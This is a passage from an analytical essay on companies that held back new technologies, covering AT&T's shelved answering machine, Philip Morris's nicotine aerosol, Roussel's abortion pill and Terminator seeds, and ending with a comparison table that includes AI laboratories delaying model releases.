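Schmidt was right that face recognition could do harm, and he predicted that another company would release it. Google's car engineers were right to worry that drivers would become inattentive. Both technologies still reached users because Google controlled only its own products. Tesla could buy cameras and sensors from suppliers, and Clearview could copy photographs from the open internet.

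Each rival also weighed the risks differently. Tesla could point out that human drivers already cause many crashes and that it had told its customers to stay alert. Clearview could point to the criminals its app had helped catch. These benefits were real, but in driving they were hard to separate from the danger. Google's volunteers enjoyed the system because it let them relax, but relaxing also led them to stop watching the road.

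A supplier's refusal can delay a product only while the customer has no alternative. Mobileye, an Israeli company that provided the camera technology for the first version of Tesla's Autopilot, parted with Tesla in 2016, and its chairman said Tesla was pushing the limits of safety. Tesla disputed his account and developed its own replacement.

Google's warning had little force under American law, because carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and the regulator, NHTSA, usually acts only after it finds a defect. NHTSA needed crashes to investigate, and the Autopilot recall came eight years after the system's release.

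Google also shared its evidence too late to influence that release. It published its account of the trial in October 2015, as systems like Autopilot were coming to market (The Verge, *Google points out that people suck at taking control of semi-autonomous cars*, 2015). It did not show the videos publicly until October 2017. If Google had released them in 2013, regulators and carmakers would have had about two years to consider stricter checks on drivers before Autopilot went on the road. They might still have done nothing, but footage of a person asleep at 55 miles per hour would have been harder to dismiss than a competitor's general warning.

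## Magnetic recording at Bell Laboratories and the e-cigarette at Philip Morris

Google could keep its own driving system off the road but could not stop anyone from buying a Tesla. AT&T, which held a monopoly on the American telephone network, had much more control over its market. In the 1930s it shelved a working answering machine, and its rules kept customers from connecting machines made by others. Philip Morris had no such control when it shelved a forerunner of the e-cigarette in the 1990s, yet about ten years passed before another firm sold one. The motives of both companies are unusually clear because historians and health researchers have read their internal papers.

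### Hickman's answering machine

Magnetic recording dates from 1898, when the Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen invented the telegraphone, which stored sound on a magnetised steel wire. He had no electronic amplifier, so playback was weak. The American company that made the machine probably sold no more than 170, according to *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* (1995).

Clarence Hickman's first job at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, was to improve magnetic recording. In a 1978 letter reproduced in *Clarence Hickman #2* (Brady, 1999), he recalled that the telegraphone's wire had to move at about six feet per second. He replaced the wire with thin steel tape and got much better recordings at nine inches per second. He thought the idea had not required much intelligence.

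By 1934 Hickman had an answering machine about six feet tall in his office, according to Wu's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*. For six months that year, callers to Bell Laboratories heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message. Dictaphone and other firms were pressing Bell to make magnetic recorders. AT&T's management instead dropped the idea of selling them, according to *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004), which summarizes a 1993 article by the historian Mark Clark. Clark had come across Hickman's notebook in the company's archives. The 60 years in Wu's title refer to how long the work stayed hidden, not how long the public waited for the technology.

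### Fear for the telephone call

AT&T's managers feared that people would use the telephone less if they thought their calls were reasonably likely to be recorded. This "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone", one executive wrote in 1930, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*. Managers expected businessmen to negotiate less freely by telephone and others to stop discussing anything illegal or immoral. Customers were already uneasy about privacy because wiretapping was legal.

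This fear differed from the replacement effect, because an answering machine does not replace the telephone. It might even have earned AT&T money from calls that would otherwise have gone unanswered. But a caller could not tell which telephones had recorders attached, so the managers thought that a few machines could make every call less attractive. Because a rival's recorder would do the same damage as AT&T's own, releasing first would not have protected the company, though keeping all recorders off its lines might have.

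The American Telegraphone Company, which had failed to sell Poulsen's machine, claimed that AT&T feared losing up to a third of its business. The company had reason to blame AT&T for its failure, so the figure is weak evidence. Saunders and Levine mention two other motives in AT&T's papers. AT&T wanted to control everything connected to its network, and it worried that entering new markets would attract antitrust investigators.

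Wu calls AT&T delusional, since people kept using telephones after recorders became common. The managers were wrong about how recorders would affect telephone use, but their concern for privacy was reasonable. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated AT&T, shared that concern. *Telephone Recording Inquiry*, a White House memo (Roberts, 1983), cites a 1947 report in which the FCC decided to permit the recording of long-distance calls only if the other party knew about it. The FCC's final rules required a beep every 12 to 18 seconds.

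### Tape recorders from Germany

In Germany, the electrical company AEG and the chemical company BASF were developing a better recorder, based on the work of Fritz Pfleumer, who had glued iron powder to a strip of paper. Engel and Hammar's *A Selected History of Magnetic Recording* describes how BASF replaced the paper with plastic while AEG built the machine. After working together for two and a half years, the companies demonstrated their Magnetophon in Berlin in August 1935, about a year after Hickman's trial. An hour of their tape cost about a seventh as much as an hour of steel tape for a competing German machine.

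AT&T's secrecy made little difference to AEG, which did not need Hickman's notebook. Other European engineers were building steel-tape recorders, and the BBC had one in 1935. Saunders and Levine did not trace whether the technologies they studied reached the market elsewhere, but magnetic recording did within about a year.

The Magnetophon's early sales were small. It cost 1,350 Reichsmarks, more than five months' pay for a trained technician, and AEG built only about 100 machines in the two years after introducing an improved model in 1936. Recordings were noisy and distorted until 1940, when Walter Weber, an engineer at the German state broadcaster, added a rapidly alternating current to the signal at the recording head. This technique, called AC bias, made tape good enough for music.

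American production began during the Second World War, when the government paid the Armour Research Foundation and the Brush Development Company to supply magnetic recorders to the military. A civilian market followed. John Mullin, an Army technician, brought a Magnetophon home from Germany. He worked with the Californian company Ampex on the Model 200, a commercial recorder introduced in 1948, according to the Computer History Museum's *1935*.

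Americans therefore waited up to 14 years after Hickman's trial for a good tape recorder, but AT&T's restraint explains only part of the delay. Engineers at BASF and AEG had tried AC bias in the 1930s without success. Weber made it work well in the Magnetophon only in 1940, and the war then took up much of industry's capacity. AT&T's telephone rules also did not prevent another American firm from making a recorder for offices or radio stations. In an engineering convention paper, Clark (1993) attributed the slow American growth of magnetic recording to social and economic factors. If AT&T had sold Hickman's recorder in the mid-1930s, Americans might have had a dictation machine about ten years sooner, but they would still have waited for one that recorded music well.

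### Control of the telephone line

Rivals could sell a tape recorder without AT&T's help, but an answering machine had to work with its network. AT&T's local companies banned "foreign attachments", equipment they had not supplied or approved. They interpreted the ban broadly, objecting even to the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. They thought the rule could extend to a plastic cover on a telephone book, according to History of Computer Communications.

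The ban had been blocking answering machines for years before Hickman built his. Firms offered phonograph-based machines from the early 1920s, but AT&T's opposition confined them to the private telephone systems of large companies, as *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* explains. The ability to build an answering machine was therefore not rare. The ban caused nearly all of the delay, because if AT&T had merely declined to sell a machine and let customers connect other firms' models, the public would not have had to wait for Hickman's.

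General Electric and Westinghouse had less control over the lamp market. Saunders and Levine report that the two companies held back fluorescent lighting, partly because electric utilities feared that efficient lamps would reduce demand for power. They released it in 1938, after a new competitor, Sylvania, had successfully introduced its own. A maker of answering machines could not put the same pressure on AT&T, because its customers needed AT&T's permission to use the machines.

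AT&T found it harder to stop people from recording conversations. A coil under a desk could pick up a call from a nearby telephone without being wired to it. The ban covered such coils too, but the Bell companies stopped enforcing it during the war, when the military and its suppliers wanted recorders. In early 1946 three large manufacturers estimated that about 19,000 of their telephone recorders were in use in the United States. The FCC found that properly connected recorders did not harm the service, and it authorised their use from 1948.

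A coil can pick up the sound of a call, but an answering machine must also answer it, either by closing the telephone's circuit or by lifting the handset. AT&T's rules covered both electrical and mechanical devices. Even after 1948, the FCC left the telephone companies in charge of any wired connection.

AT&T introduced its own answering machine, the Peatrophone, in 1951. It used two phonograph turntables instead of magnetic tape, according to Invention & Technology's *The Answering Machine* (2000). Magnetic answering machines reached the American market in 1953. History of Computer Communications recounts that in 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T's restrictions on attachments had been unlawful from the beginning. Telephone companies then demanded an expensive coupling device between their lines and other firms' equipment, which was still an obstacle for buyers in the 1970s.

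| What people were waiting for | What ended the wait | Years after Hickman's 1934 trial |
|---|---|---|
| A tape recorder, in Germany | AEG's Magnetophon, 1935 | 1 |
| A good tape recorder made in America | Ampex's Model 200, 1948 | 14 |
| An answering machine from AT&T | The Peatrophone, 1951 | 17 |
| A magnetic answering machine in America | Other firms' machines, 1953 | 19 |
| A legal right to attach other firms' equipment | The FCC's ruling, 1968 | 34 |

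A delay of about 17 years is plausible for American businesses. They clearly wanted a way to take messages, because in 1936 AT&T began letting customers forward calls to switchboards where operators wrote messages down. Recording History's *AT&T's Response* describes these services as reliable but expensive.

Households probably lost much less. The best answering machines still cost $800 to $900 in the early 1970s, and sales rose sharply only in the 1980s, when the average price fell below $100. Few families would have bought a six-foot machine during the Depression. Demand abroad also seems to have been modest. One manufacturer told the FCC that it had sold 1,477 telephone recorders in 39 foreign countries between 1930 and 1945, although the war must have reduced that number.

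Poor quality alone probably doesn't explain why Hickman's machine was not sold. Steel tape was heavy and difficult to edit, and a badly threaded spool could fly apart, but these faults mattered more to broadcasters than to someone taking telephone messages. Even so, the BBC kept using steel-tape machines until 1954. Hickman's tape was also thinner and slower than the BBC's. From the dimensions that he and Engel and Hammar give, it used about a twelfth as much steel per minute. His machine had worked for six months with real callers. It was large and probably expensive, and its price might have limited its sales, but the managers' memos show that they had other reasons to stop.

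### Philip Morris's nicotine aerosol

In 1990 Philip Morris began work on a device that would let people inhale nicotine without burning tobacco. Health worries and social disapproval were leading smokers to try nicotine replacement products, and the company wanted something to offer them. Dutra, Grana and Glantz (2017) reviewed more than 1,000 industry documents and based *Philip Morris research on precursors to the modern e-cigarette since 1990* on 40 of them.

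By 1994 Philip Morris had a capillary aerosol generator, which turned liquid into a fine mist by heating it in a very narrow tube. A modern e-cigarette also heats a liquid, containing nicotine, into an aerosol that the user inhales. But in the middle and late 1990s the company concentrated on using the generator to deliver medicines. Dutra and colleagues attribute the change to the company's uncertainty about how a nicotine aerosol would affect the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) attempts to regulate tobacco.

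A device that delivered only nicotine would also have been awkward to explain. Philip Morris was telling courts and Congress that nicotine was not addictive and that the company did not manipulate the nicotine in its cigarettes. Berman's *Tobacco Litigation, E-Cigarettes, and the Cigarette Endgame* describes the company's concern that the device would undermine both claims.

The company also had a commercial motive. It regarded the generator as a defensive project, to be sold only if competitors or regulators forced it to. William Farone, a former research director, said Philip Morris always worried about "losing the damn gold mine they have". A 1998 company report recognised the device's medical potential but concluded that further research on it was not in the company's business interests. As at AT&T, managers were worried about more than lost sales. In this case, a cleaner way to take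 nicotine would have made ordinary cigarettes harder to defend in court.

### Other cigarette companies with the same problem

Other firms had parts of the technology long before Philip Morris. By 1962, British American Tobacco (BAT) had a working model of Ariel, a device in which heat from an outer layer of tobacco vaporised nicotine in an inner tube. Two years later BAT added citric acid to make the vapour easier to inhale. The project's leader reported in 1965 that the goal was achievable, but BAT cancelled the project in 1969.

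Berman cites the historian Stephan Risi, who thinks BAT hid Ariel because it worked and could have threatened cigarettes. *Electronic Cigarettes and Youth in the United States* allows for a less damning explanation, that the design was imperfect. Both explanations may be true, because the prototype was harsher to inhale than today's products and cigarettes were still selling very well.

In the early 1970s R.J. Reynolds experimented with nicotine salts, which are made by combining nicotine with an acid and are less harsh than nicotine alone. It patented some of them but never combined them with its other research to make a vaping product. Decades later two Stanford graduate students studied this work, cited a Reynolds patent in their own application and founded the e-cigarette company JUUL.

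At least three large companies therefore had relevant technology before 2003, but they did not behave like independent rivals. Each sold cigarettes and faced similar lawsuits, so they usually had the same reasons to hold back.

The companies may also have put pressure on each other. Liggett & Myers developed a cigarette called XA, with additives meant to make the smoke less likely to cause cancer, and declared the work a success in 1979, but never sold it. Saunders and Levine quote James Mold, Liggett's assistant research director, who said the company's president had heard from someone at Philip Morris that "they would clobber us" if Liggett tried to sell it. Mold's account is second-hand and comes from a lawsuit against the industry. He also said that Liggett's managers feared a safer cigarette would incriminate the ones they already sold, which would have been reason enough not to sell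 XA, even without a threat.

Outsiders did not have that conflict of interest, but they needed money and a manufacturer. In the 1960s, the American inventor Herbert Gilbert patented a smokeless device that heated a nicotine solution. Nobody manufactured it, according to a timeline by Oxford University Press (2014).

### Hon Lik's e-cigarette

Hon Lik was a Chinese pharmacist who smoked heavily and had lost his father to lung cancer. He reportedly got the idea for an e-cigarette after a night of bad dreams while wearing a nicotine patch, according to *Electronic cigarettes*. He began experimenting in 2003, and his device went on sale in China in May 2004. Sales passed 100,000 units in the first year, according to *The first commercially successful electronic cigarette*, an episode of the BBC's Witness History.

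Ruyan, the company Hon co-founded, soon faced imitators. *China's e-cigarette inventor fights for financial rewards* (Hancock, 2013) reports his complaint that copies and legal disputes had kept him from getting rich. E-cigarettes reached the United States in 2007. By 2014 people could buy them in more than 60 countries and regions, and factories in Shenzhen made about 90% of the world's supply, according to *Safety Assessment of Electronic Cigarettes and Their Relationship with Cardiovascular Disease*.

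Before 2003, there were few firms that could build an e-cigarette, saw a market for it and had no cigarettes to protect. A shortage of firms able to build the device does not explain the long wait well. Hon took about a year to get from experiments to a product without a tobacco company's laboratories, and many manufacturers copied it once he had shown that it would sell. However, the copying shows only what manufacturers could do in the mid-2000s. Small rechargeable batteries were probably worse and more expensive in 1994, so fewer outsiders could have built a good e-cigarette then.

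### How unfinished the Philip Morris device was

Glantz (2021) wrote in a blog post, *E-cig inventor Hon Lik is still smoking*, that Philip Morris had a functioning e-cigarette by the mid-1990s. The study he co-wrote claimed only that the generator embodied the basic technology. Zachary Cahn and Lindsay Eckhaus, who also studied the company's documents, concluded that Philip Morris was not "sitting on a finished version", but thought that business and regulatory concerns were bigger obstacles than engineering. Berman, who argues for suing the industry, quotes both findings but gives more weight to the second.

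The 1994 generator was therefore probably not ready for release. A competent firm with nothing to lose would not have sold it as it was, but might well have kept developing it until it was ready to sell. Philip Morris held back mainly by turning to medicines instead of finishing the product.

How long Philip Morris delayed the e-cigarette depends on how long its remaining work would have taken. If the company had needed three more years, it could have launched in 1997, about seven years before Ruyan's product appeared in China and ten years before e-cigarettes reached the United States. But after resuming work in 2001, the company took until 2013 to sell an e-cigarette. If it had also needed 12 years the first time, it would have launched in 2006, after Ruyan and a year before e-cigarettes reached the United States.

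Philip Morris had little reason to hurry after 2001, so three years seems closer to what a determined company would have needed. A delay of five to ten years is therefore plausible, though the American figure is less certain because the FDA might have kept the product off the market. Counting from Ariel in 1965 would overstate the delay, at 39 years, because Ariel was a harsh prototype and not equivalent to a modern e-cigarette.

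Other products that the industry sold lend more support to the sceptical reading. Reynolds marketed Premier and Eclipse, which heated tobacco instead of burning it, and both failed. Philip Morris released a similar product, Accord, in the late 1990s. The companies were therefore willing to sell some alternatives to ordinary cigarettes, but smokers did not always want them, and an early nicotine aerosol might have failed too. However, the historian Robert Proctor, whom Berman cites, suspects that the companies were content to see such products fail because they could then blame smokers for refusing a safer choice. Ruyan's early sales also suggest that an imperfect device could find customers when its maker wanted it to succeed.

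It is less clear how much the public lost by waiting. E-cigarettes are almost certainly less toxic than cigarettes, and smokers who switched completely would probably benefit greatly. But many people, including Hon, use both. E-cigarettes have also attracted teenagers, and in 2019, 27.5% of American high school students said they had used one in the past month. Glantz, a long-standing critic of the industry, argues that the devices keep people smoking.

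### How the large firms followed

The cigarette companies responded slowly to Ruyan. Google released a rival to ChatGPT within four months, but Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, did not launch its MarkTen e-cigarette until 2013, nine years after Ruyan's launch and six years after e-cigarettes reached America. That same year, a subsidiary of Imperial Tobacco paid $75 million for the patents of the company Hon had co-founded. Lorillard, another American cigarette company, already owned the e-cigarette brand blu.

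The slow response fits the defensive plan in Philip Morris's documents. E-cigarettes were not an urgent threat while they were new and few smokers used them. The large firms entered the market once independent companies had shown that the product could attract customers and survive regulation. Berman adds that the independents had shown e-cigarettes could sell without destroying cigarette profits, since many customers bought both.

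Altria's long head start in research did not give it a successful product. It withdrew MarkTen in 2018, according to *Informing iQOS Regulations in the United States*. It also bought 35% of JUUL, whose founders had made better use of Reynolds's old research than Reynolds had.

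## Two cases where restraint lasted

Anyone who wanted to sell the abortion pill mifepristone to Americans in 1990 needed the consent of its French owner and the approval of the US government, whereas Hon Lik did not need a tobacco company's consent to sell his e-cigarette. Americans got the pill 12 years after the French did. The delay has been even longer for sterile seeds, which would stop farmers from replanting part of their harvest. The technology's owners obtained a patent in 1998, and no company is known to have sold the seeds. Both cases are extreme, so they help explain what makes restraint last but not how often it does.

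### The French withdrawal

Chemists at the French drug company Roussel Uclaf made mifepristone, also called RU-486, in 1980. It blocks progesterone, a hormone that sustains pregnancy. It ended about 80% of early pregnancies when taken alone, and about 95% when women also took a prostaglandin, a drug that makes the womb contract. France approved the combination on 23 September 1988.

Anti-abortion groups threatened to boycott Roussel and its majority owner, the German chemicals company Hoechst. Hoechst made about a quarter of its $23 billion in sales in the United States, according to Charo's *A Political History of RU-486* (1991). One analyst thought the pill might bring in $200 million to $250 million a year there. A boycott that cost Hoechst about 4% of its American sales would have cancelled out that revenue. The threat was credible because the American company Upjohn had stopped its own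 research on abortion drugs in 1985 after a two-year boycott. Upjohn, however, blamed regulation and lawsuits.

Roussel announced on 26 October that it was withdrawing the pill. By then it had contracts to supply China, Spain, Britain and the Scandinavian countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French Drug Firm Bows to Protest, Halts Abortion Pill*. Two days later the French health minister, Claude Evin, ordered Roussel to resume sales, calling the pill "the moral property of women". The state owned 36% of Roussel, and a 1968 law allowed the minister to license another company if Roussel refused.

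Roussel's chairman, Edouard Sakiz, had voted for the withdrawal but welcomed the order because it moved the blame to the government. Some observers suspected that he and Evin had planned the episode, which both men denied. Either way, the government could end Roussel's restraint in France within days because it could give the product to someone else.

### The barriers in the United States

No American official had given Roussel a similar order. In March 1989 Hoechst told abortion opponents that it did not intend to sell the pill outside France, according to *A Brief Chronology in the Fight to Make RU 486 Available*, a timeline by the Feminist Majority Foundation, which campaigned for the pill. Roussel later sold it in Britain and Sweden but refused to license it to anyone in the United States.

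A company that wanted to sell the pill without Roussel's help first had to deal with the patent. Charo expected it to expire in 1999, but The Pink Sheet's *Mifeprex patent extension* (2002) reported that a two-year extension would protect the pill until January 2004. A rival that waited for the patent to expire would have entered the market after the pill was already on sale.

The next barrier was FDA approval. The agency considers a drug only when a sponsor submits evidence that it is safe and effective. Charo estimated that approval would cost up to $50 million and take four to seven years. Roussel already had much of the evidence, but nobody could force the company to share it. The British government could license an unused patent to another firm, but that firm would still have needed about two years to repeat Roussel's trials. American trials also had to use a different prostaglandin,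 because the European ones were not licensed in the United States.

Those trials required pills, which Roussel stopped supplying for American abortion research in 1989. The University of Southern California, which had given the drug to more than 300 women, ran out in February 1990, according to *Abortion*, a report for the US Congress (Johnson 2001).

Finally, a company had to make the pill in quantity. Large drug companies had the factories and the money, but opponents could boycott their many other products. Searle, which owned the American rights to a similar drug called Epostane, said it had no plan to sell it. A company with only one product would have no other sales at risk, but it would struggle to pay for trials and a factory. Ten American companies contacted Roussel after Bill Clinton became president in 1993. Roussel would have preferred a large manufacturer, but Johnson reports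 that only smaller companies and non-profit groups came forward.

Copying the drug was much easier than selling it. In April 1993 Larry Lader, who led the campaign group Abortion Rights Mobilization, announced that scientists in New York State had copied the drug. The FDA later allowed his group to test its copy, and by January 1998 about 1,600 people had taken it. But the group could provide the copy only in research trials, so most American women still had to wait.

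### From the patent gift to approval

The American government began to encourage Roussel shortly before Clinton took office. In December 1992 the head of the FDA invited the company to apply and estimated that a review might take only six months. Clinton then ordered officials to look for ways to bring the pill to the United States. Campaigners also threatened the company with a law that they said would let Congress remove the patent on a product its owner was not selling in the country.

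In April 1993 Roussel reached a preliminary agreement with the Population Council, a non-profit research organisation in New York. Roussel would supply pills for a trial, and an American company would manufacture them for sale, according to The Blue Sheet's *RU 486 Will Be Manufactured by U.S. Company* (1993). The two sides took another 13 months to settle the details. On 16 May 1994 Roussel gave its American patent rights to the council without payment.

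The council raised $16 million, ran a trial with 2,121 women and applied to the FDA in March 1996. Six months later the FDA said it was likely to approve the pill once the council supplied more information, including the final trial results and manufacturing details.

The council then had trouble finding a manufacturer. The Hungarian company Gedeon Richter had agreed in 1995 to make the pill but backed out in February 1997. Roussel had shared its manufacturing know-how but never supplied pills for the American market, according to Ulmann's *The Development of Mifepristone (RU486), 1980 to 2023*. The council eventually used Hua Lian, a company near Shanghai, which spent three years improving its factory and retraining its staff to meet international standards. The FDA approved the pill on 28 September 2000, and sales began that November.

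### How much of the gap was Roussel's doing

The table breaks the 12 years between French and American approval into periods. The dates come from Johnson and from GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2008), an official review of how the FDA handled the pill.

| Period | Months | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| September 1988 to January 1993 | 52 | Roussel does not apply or license the pill, and the White House opposes abortion |
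| January 1993 to May 1994 | 16 | The White House wants the pill, and Roussel negotiates |
| May 1994 to March 1996 | 22 | The Population Council runs its trial and prepares an application |
| March to September 1996 | 6 | The FDA carries out its first review |
| September 1996 to August 1999 | 35 | The council looks for a manufacturer and completes its reply to the FDA |
| August 1999 to September 2000 | 13 | The FDA carries out two more reviews |

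Trials and reviews took 41 months, and any sponsor would have needed some time for them. If Roussel had begun that work in September 1988 and made the pills itself, it might have won approval in early 1992. Americans would then have had the pill about eight and a half years sooner.

That estimate assumes that the FDA would have judged the application fairly under President George H. W. Bush, who opposed abortion. If the agency had instead blocked the pill until he left office, Roussel could still have finished its trials by then, and a six-month review would have led to approval in about July 1993, seven years before the actual date. On these assumptions, Roussel's restraint accounts for seven to eight and a half years of the gap and government hostility for at most a year and a half. Ordinary testing and review explain the rest.

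Roussel's share of the delay is smaller if other manufacturers are to blame for the 35 months after September 1996. By then Roussel had given up its American rights, and other companies were staying away because they feared boycotts and violence. Without those months, Roussel's restraint accounts for roughly four to six years. But Roussel could have avoided the search for another manufacturer by supplying the pills itself, so the higher estimate, which includes those months, better reflects how much sooner the public could have had them.

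The government also influenced Roussel's decision. A lawyer for the company told Congress in 1994 that it had stayed out of the American market because of Bush's opposition. That opposition cannot be the whole explanation, because Roussel withdrew the pill in France before Bush became president, and Hoechst gave its assurance to abortion opponents three months before the FDA banned people from importing the pill for their own use. However, Roussel decided to stop supplying American researchers shortly after the import ban. In 1992 a federal judge found that the ban was based on politics rather than concern for safety, but higher courts left it in force.

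### China and the countries that waited longer

Hoechst also opposed sales of the pill in China, where Roussel had won approval in 1988. Chinese companies responded by making their own copies, according to Ulmann. Roussel could not use its patent to stop them because China had not joined the international patent convention. Charo had thought China could easily copy the drug but lacked adequate factories. But Hua Lian began making it in about 1991, roughly three years after the French approval, and two other Chinese companies also made it. Johnson dates Chinese approval to 1991, but may be referring to a domestic version.

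By 2000, doctors in China were using the drug for about half of the country's ten million abortions a year. The Chinese government wanted the drug, no patent blocked local manufacturers, and they did little business in the United States that activists could boycott. Hoechst's restraint therefore delayed the drug much less in China than in the United States, even though the United States had far more companies able to make it.

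Hoechst gave up the pill altogether in 1997. According to *Boycott threat forces French company to abandon RU486*, it had bought the rest of an American drug business and raised its US market share from 1% to about 4%, so a boycott would now cost it more. It transferred the rights outside the United States to Exelgyn, a new company with no other products, run by Sakiz. Exelgyn had trouble finding a manufacturer too, but by 1999 the pill had approval in many more European countries.

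Canada approved mifepristone only in 2015 and Japan only in 2023, although Ulmann says no patent has covered it since 2007. An approval rule can therefore keep a product off the market even after anyone is free to copy it, because someone must still be willing to pay for an application.

### How a sterile seed would work

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and the seed company Delta and Pine Land received a patent on a way to make crops produce sterile seed. Critics called the method Terminator. It was meant for crops such as wheat, cotton and soybeans, which farmers can grow from saved seed. Because farmers could not replant sterile seed, a company that had spent years improving such a crop could sell them new seed every season.

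The company still needed fertile plants to produce the seed it sold, so the design included a switch. Engineers would give the plant a gene for a toxin that kills the embryo late in a seed's development, but block that gene with an extra piece of DNA. A second gene would make an enzyme to cut out the block, and a third would keep the second turned off. Just before selling the seed, the company would treat it with a chemical that disabled the third gene's product, and the enzyme would then remove the block. The farmer's crop would grow normally but produce dead seeds.

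This switch would have to work in almost every seed, or a farmer could defeat the protection by accepting one thin harvest. Suppose it failed in 5% of seeds and each plant produced 40 seeds. A farmer who replanted the harvest would get only a twentieth of the usual number of plants, but those plants would be fertile, and together they would produce enough seed to plant the field twice over.

### Monsanto's pledge

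Monsanto, then a leading producer of genetically modified seed, agreed to merge with Delta and Pine Land in May 1998. Pesticide Action Network's *Monsanto Won't Commercialize Terminator* describes how the bid turned Terminator into a public relations disaster. Critics said Terminator seeds would hurt poor farmers who could not afford to buy new seed each year. The Rockefeller Foundation, a charity, had paid for much research on crops for poor countries. In June 1999 its president, Gordon Conway, urged Monsanto's board to disavow the technology.

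On 4 October 1999, Monsanto's chief executive promised not to sell seed-sterilising technology. In *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro*, Shapiro (1999) also wrote that Monsanto did not yet own any such technology, that its usefulness was "speculative", and that it was at least five years from any possible sale. He kept open the option of developing another method, which would leave seeds fertile but switch off the valuable trait Monsanto had added. ETC Group, one of Monsanto's main critics, objected to this exception in *Terminator Terminated?* (1999).

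Monsanto therefore gave up a technology it could not yet have released. Shapiro estimated that the earliest possible launch was October 2004, so for at least the first five years Monsanto was waiting because the technology wasn't ready, not out of restraint. The pledge tied Monsanto's hands, in CSET's terms, but it cost the company no current revenue.

Observers disagreed about why Monsanto made the promise. *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle* (Graham, 2001) gives most weight to Conway's rebuke, but also mentions the technology's uncertain commercial value, the company's falling share price and the risk of scaring off potential partners. Some experts quoted in Down To Earth's *Going slow on terminators* (1999) thought Monsanto feared that American farmers would abandon genetically modified seed. Like Hoechst, Monsanto had a large business that a small, controversial product could damage.

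### Why nobody sells sterile seeds

In May 2000 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, recommended that governments not approve sterile-seed crops for field tests until there was enough scientific evidence to justify the tests. They reaffirmed this in March 2006, by which time Brazil had banned the technology by law. The recommendation has no expiry date, but it is not binding, and the United States, home of both patent owners, never joined the treaty.

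Monsanto's pledge cannot explain why the seeds stayed off the market in the early years. The merger collapsed in December 1999, leaving the patent with Delta and Pine Land and the Department of Agriculture, neither of which had made the pledge. Delta and Pine Land said it would continue developing the technology, but it never sold a sterile seed. Monsanto bought the company in 2007, and the pledge may have mattered more after that, although Monsanto's position was not always clear. In 2003, GMWatch complained in *Monsanto promotes terminator seed technology* that a Monsanto employee had helped write a seed industry paper in favour of the technology.

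The patent is an even weaker explanation. It could stop other companies from using this method, but Delta and Pine Land wanted to use it, and other firms had patented their own methods. The American patent, granted in 1998, has also expired, and no new seller has appeared.

Weak demand is a better explanation. Sterile seed benefits the company that sells it but prevents farmers from saving seed. Farmers would buy it only for some other valuable trait, and would then prefer a competitor's fertile seed with the same trait. Seed companies also had other ways to protect their sales. Most maize farmers already bought new hybrid seed each year because saved hybrid seed performs poorly, and Monsanto's American customers signed contracts not to save its seed.

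Sterility would have been most useful to seed companies in countries where such contracts were hard to enforce. Opposition was often strongest in those countries, and many of their governments supported the moratorium. The moratorium had no legal force, but it probably still mattered because a company would hesitate to spend years perfecting a seed that it might not be able to test or sell in its most promising markets.

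Technical difficulty and weak demand probably explain most of the wait, with the moratorium further reducing the incentive to solve the remaining problems. Restraint and regulation have delayed the seeds by up to 22 years if they would otherwise have been ready in late 2004, but not at all if they would never have worked reliably or no farmer would have bought them.

### What Google lacked in 2022

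Roussel's patent covered the mifepristone molecule, so a competitor could not sell the drug in the United States without permission. Google had a patent on the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, but did not use it to stop OpenAI. A lawsuit could have taken years, and OpenAI might have challenged the patent or changed its own design to avoid infringing.

OpenAI also did not need government approval to launch ChatGPT. It launched 13 days after deciding to, whereas the Population Council needed more than six years after it received the patent. Anthropic, which was holding back Claude at the time, had no more protection from rivals than Google did.

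Large drug companies all had other products that activists could boycott, so the fear that stopped Hoechst also stopped most of its competitors. OpenAI, by contrast, had much less to lose than Google. Farmers also had little reason to want sterile seeds, while the public adopted ChatGPT within days of its release.

A private firm can create some of these protections for itself. It can patent an invention and refuse to license it, and it can keep its test data and manufacturing methods secret, as Roussel did and Google largely did not. It can also make a public promise, but the promise binds only that firm.

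A firm cannot create an approval rule or an international moratorium, though it can ask governments for one and give them evidence. It also cannot make its rivals fear a boycott or make their customers indifferent. Even AT&T's control of its network depended on a regulator letting it ban other firms' equipment.

Patents, the strongest protection a firm can obtain, have limits too. They expire, and a government that wants the product may override them, as France threatened to do. The owner must also publish a description of the invention, which makes it easier to copy in countries where the patent doesn't apply.

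## What separates the short delays from the long ones

Americans waited years for the abortion pill and the answering machine, but only months for a chatbot. The table lists all eleven cases, roughly from the shortest delay to the longest. "So far" marks a holding time that had not ended by December 2026.

| Leader and product | Reason for holding back | Capable rivals | Cost of copying | Legal or physical barrier | Holding time | Estimated delay | What ended the restraint |
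|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first Claude | Fear of starting a race | About 3 | A large training run | None | About 6 months | About 3 months | ChatGPT |
| OpenAI, DALL-E 2 | Misuse | 3 | About $600,000 | None | 6 months | 3 to 4.5 months | Better filters, after rivals had released |
| Google, LaMDA | Safety and reputation | About 3 | A large training run | None | About 10 months | Up to 6.5 months | ChatGPT |
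| OpenAI, GPT-2 | Misuse | More than 5 | About $50,000 | None | 9 months | 6 months | OpenAI's own schedule |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Hacking | 1 or 2 | A leading laboratory's budget | None | 4 months for ordinary work, 10 so far for hacking | 2.5 to 8 months | Safeguards, for ordinary work only |
| Google, highway driving | Inattentive drivers | A few | Cheaper sensors and a carmaker | None | 14 years so far | About 1 year, 3 at most | Nothing |
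| Google, face recognition | Privacy | At least 3 | Low | Websites' terms of use | More than 10 years so far | 2 to 3 years | Nothing |
| Philip Morris, nicotine aerosol | Cigarette profits and lawsuits | 2 cigarette firms, few outsiders | About a year's work | None | About 16 years | 5 to 10 years | Independent firms' success |
| Roussel, abortion pill in the US | Boycott threats | Many | Low, plus up to $50 million for approval | Patent and drug approval | Never sold it there | 7 to 8.5 years | Government pressure |
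| AT&T, answering machine | Fear of fewer calls | Several | Modest | Ban on other firms' equipment | 17 years | 17 years | AT&T's own launch |
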